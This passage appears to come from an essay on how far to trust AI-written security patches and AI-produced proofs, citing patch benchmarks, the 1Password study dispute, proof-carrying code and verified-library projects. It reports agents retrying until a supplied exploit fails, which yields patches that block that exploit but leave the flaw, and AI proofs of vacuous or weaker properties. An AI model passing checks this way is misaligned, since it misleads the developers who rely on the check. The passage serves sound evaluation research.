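| RoboDuck with GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 64% |

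For Codex, a stopped exploit is almost no evidence that the patch is right. All its correct patches stopped the exploit, but so did 93 percent of its faulty ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.07. For RoboDuck the ratio is about 4.2, because only 24 percent of its faulty patches stopped the exploit. The agents had the exploit while they worked and could keep trying until it failed. The better ones nearly always managed this, so running the exploit again on their finished patches added little evidence.

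One of their examples, from an earlier benchmark, concerns mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. In one situation it didn't, so the part of mruby that runs the program treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have. The maintainers corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was a list.

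The supplied exploit then failed, but other functions still had the same problem. If the first value was a list, the program passed the new check and silently computed its answer from the wrong values.

Shen and colleagues may sometimes be too strict, since a maintainer might accept a patch that treats a harmless input slightly differently from the maintainer's own fix. They may also be too lenient, because they spent only about twenty minutes per flaw searching for further inputs.

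*P2Patch* (2026) describes how to build this search into the repair. After a patch blocks the first exploit, the system attacks the patched program, looking for other ways to reach the same flaw. Every bypass it confirms becomes a permanent test, and the final patch must also leave normal behaviour intact. Surviving this search is better evidence that a patch fixes the flaw than stopping a single exploit script, provided the system is good at finding bypasses.

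### The dispute over 1Password's figures

Two widely quoted figures about AI patches seem to contradict each other. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0 percent of patches fully fixed a flaw without materially changing the software's behavior. The security firm Trail of Bits replied that 86 percent of the patches it counted blocked the supplied exploit.

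1Password, which makes a password manager, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six recent vulnerabilities, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. Fixing each vulnerability required changes in several places. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. Of the rest, 26.0 percent were clean fixes, 20.1 percent closed the flaw but changed other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input, and 53.9 percent left the flaw open, created a new one, or both.

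More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were also fragile. Spring AI, one of the six projects, passed users' text to a component that could run commands. The models often neutralized certain characters in the text, but another input might still get through. The proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one.

Wheeler's OpenSSF guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises the Trail of Bits review, which found that some of 1Password's prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models ran at default reasoning settings. The review's 86 percent figure represents 2,634 of 3,067 patches. Wheeler adds that Trail of Bits itself considers this figure far too generous as a measure of full repair.

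Both figures can be right because they measure different things. If both applied to the same 100 patches, the exploit would fail against 86 of them, but only 46 would close the flaw without opening another, so at least 40 of the 86 would still be insecure. A blocked exploit would then have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.35 as evidence that a patch is secure. This is only an illustration, because 1Password's percentages come from 6,080 patches and Trail of Bits counted about half as many.

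The 86 percent figure supports the claim that these models can usually stop the specific attack they are given. The 26 percent figure is a reason to be cautious about merging an AI's patch for a complicated flaw, particularly if the developer may have misdiagnosed it. Wrong guidance lowered the share of clean fixes to 15 percent, but carefully vetted guidance raised it only to 31 percent, so bad instructions can't explain most of the failures. The ban on testing and the default settings may explain more of them.

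The 26 percent is also less reliable than a sample of thousands of patches suggests, because the patches are repeated attempts at just six problems, and success varied considerably between problems. The figure itself depends on AI verdicts. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026) that two AI models each graded every patch, using the official fix as a baseline, and the researchers averaged the two grades. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed.

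flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the study has no human baseline. In the two projects where its author could check a human fix, the first one was faulty. Two cases are very few, but the objection matters to a team choosing between an AI's patch and a programmer's. It matters less to someone deciding whether a patch already on her screen is safe.

Both sides have interests in the dispute. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticises the study for arithmetic errors and for ignoring earlier research. It also mentions that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching programme that the study examines. Hussain and the study's authors had all worked at Trail of Bits.

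Shen and colleagues' results are the better guide because they cover 213 flaws and rely on running the patched programs. Like 1Password, Shen and colleagues found that many patches that stop the exploit are wrong, though their best agents succeeded about twice as often as 1Password's.

### Proof-carrying code

A proof can cover all inputs, including those no tester has thought of. In the 1990s George Necula worked out how to accept a proof from someone you don't trust. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the idea to an operating system that must run a stranger's program, and Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) developed it further.

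1. The host, meaning the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. For example, a program may read only entries that exist in a list.
2. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The host works out from the program itself what the proof has to show.
4. A small checker on the host tests whether each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and whether the conclusion matches.
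5. If it does, the host runs the program at full speed, with no further safety checks.

Suppose a program checks that $i$ is a valid position in a list of $n$ entries, numbered from 0, and then reads entry $i+1$. The host derives the statement

$$0\le i<n\ \Rightarrow\ 0\le i+1<n$$

This statement is false when $i=n-1$, because the program would read one entry past the end. No valid proof exists, so the checker will reject any proof the producer sends. If the producer corrects the program to read entry $i$, the statement becomes trivially true. Someone who tampers with the program after the proof is finished gains nothing, because the host derives the statement again from the program it received.

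The proof can come from a careless or hostile producer, or from a language model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit AI for this reason. If models "hallucinate nonsense", the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. For the property proved, the checker's miss rate replaces the AI's in the calculation.

The user still has to trust the policy and the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system in which these are the only two parts the user has to trust, and the checker is small enough for people to examine in machine language. Size matters because larger programs have more errors. The paper cites a finding that early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines of code.

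### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

Until recently, the main obstacle was the amount of work needed to write proofs. Verifying 8,700 lines of code in the seL4 operating system core took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it had to patch a library before the proof could succeed. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Only the proof checker has to process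 every line of the proofs, which would take a person almost six years to read at one line per second, day and night.

The comparison with seL4 makes Claude's result look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 researchers proved that the code does what a detailed specification requires. The new proofs concern 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as exiting normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the developers built in).

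For an imaginary library that reads image files, the proof would cover every file under 64 MB, which no amount of testing could do. A fuzzer that tried 10,000 files a second would need five days to test every possible four-byte file, and about 58 million years to test every eight-byte file.

The property leaves out a great deal, however. The library could decode the picture wrongly, or mix part of one customer's picture into another's, and still exit normally. The proof also covers only the way the test program uses the library, so it doesn't apply to an application that calls the library's functions in a different order or from several threads at once. The 64 MB limit is easier to deal with, since a website can refuse larger files.

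Because Claude proved the property for the compiled code, a bug in the compiler can't undermine the proof. But that code was compiled for RISC-V processors, which few servers or laptops use. The proof doesn't cover the version that runs on ordinary x86 machines, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a whole Linux process on x86.

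The proofs also assume that Linux and the processor behave as their mathematical models describe. Spectre broke this kind of assumption for seL4.

These limits determine how far a proof should change the colleague's mind. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of flawed changes have only flaws that the proved property doesn't cover, and that the AI can prove the property whenever it holds. Every sound change then comes with a proof, and so does a fraction $q$ of the flawed ones. The likelihood ratio of having a proof is

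$$\frac{P(\text{proof}\mid S)}{P(\text{proof}\mid U)}=\frac{1}{q}$$

If the property rules out 70 percent of flawed changes, the ratio is 3.3, and a 10 percent chance of a flaw falls to 3.2 percent. That is weaker evidence than a "safe" verdict from the shop's imaginary reviewer, which has a ratio of 4.5, even though the proof contains no error. If the property rules out 99 percent, the ratio is 100 and the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. A no-crash proof may be strong evidence of safety for an image library, where memory errors are a large part of the danger, but it is almost no evidence for the order page.

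### Choosing what to prove

The shop could ask for a proof about ownership instead. The property would be that, for every user $u$ and order $o$,

$$\text{shows}(u,o)\Rightarrow \text{owner}(o)=u$$

An AI that misunderstood the task might prove this instead:

$$\text{shows}(u,o)\Rightarrow \text{loggedIn}(u)$$

The flawed page satisfies the second property, so the checker would accept the proof. Even the first property is incomplete, because a page that never shows any orders satisfies it. The shop would also need to require that customers can see the orders they own. If the database records the wrong owner for an order, the page will still show it to the wrong person without violating either requirement.

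Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a verifier can accept a program while proving little that is useful about it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from earlier research. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9 percent referred to a property defined in a specification. The verifier still confirmed other things, such as that the programs eventually finish. The method's example prompt also lacked a formal statement of the expected result, so these figures don't show that Claude was unable to do better.

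Even when a proof comes with a specification, the specification can be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass. In the paper's own system, which always ties the proof to a specification, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

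People therefore have to check the statement by hand. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but to rely on them, people must trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

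That is 250 times less to read, but still the length of several books. At the error rate of the early Java browsers, 26,000 lines would contain eight or nine security bugs. Specifications that experts have reviewed line by line probably contain far fewer, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### What published guidance asks of reviewers

Wheeler's guide advises developers not to assume that an AI's fix is complete. The fix may handle only one special case, introduce a new flaw or interfere with the program's normal operation. Shen and colleagues' results support this advice, since even their best agent's patches failed in 41 percent of cases.

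Wheeler also writes that AI is especially good at local fixes and seems to struggle more with complex ones. That is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. Shen and colleagues and 1Password both chose difficult flaws, so neither tested how well AI fixes easy ones. On an older benchmark with a broader mix, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97.3 percent of the supplied exploits, but that is not a rate of correct repair. Also, 22 percent of its patches closely resembled the published fix.

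When 1Password asked the AI companies for advice, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them instead of reading them, and having experts do the final review. The first recommendation has good support. Running more exploits against Codex's patches showed that another 15.5 percent of them were faulty, and comparing their behaviour with that of a correct fix revealed a further 22.5 percent.

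The second half has less support. Neither study measured how many bad patches an expert would catch, and the previous section's experiments with human reviewers give little reason for optimism. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex patch often takes as much understanding as writing one. If so, the engineer might as well write the fix herself and then test it against every exploit the AI can devise.

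Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, recommends telling users what a proof verified, against which specification and under what assumptions. The label "formally verified" alone doesn't help them much. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique, but observes that people use the label to mean many different things and that systems with it still have bugs. If the order page is labelled that way, the colleague should first find the statement the checker accepted and see whether it mentions who owns the order.
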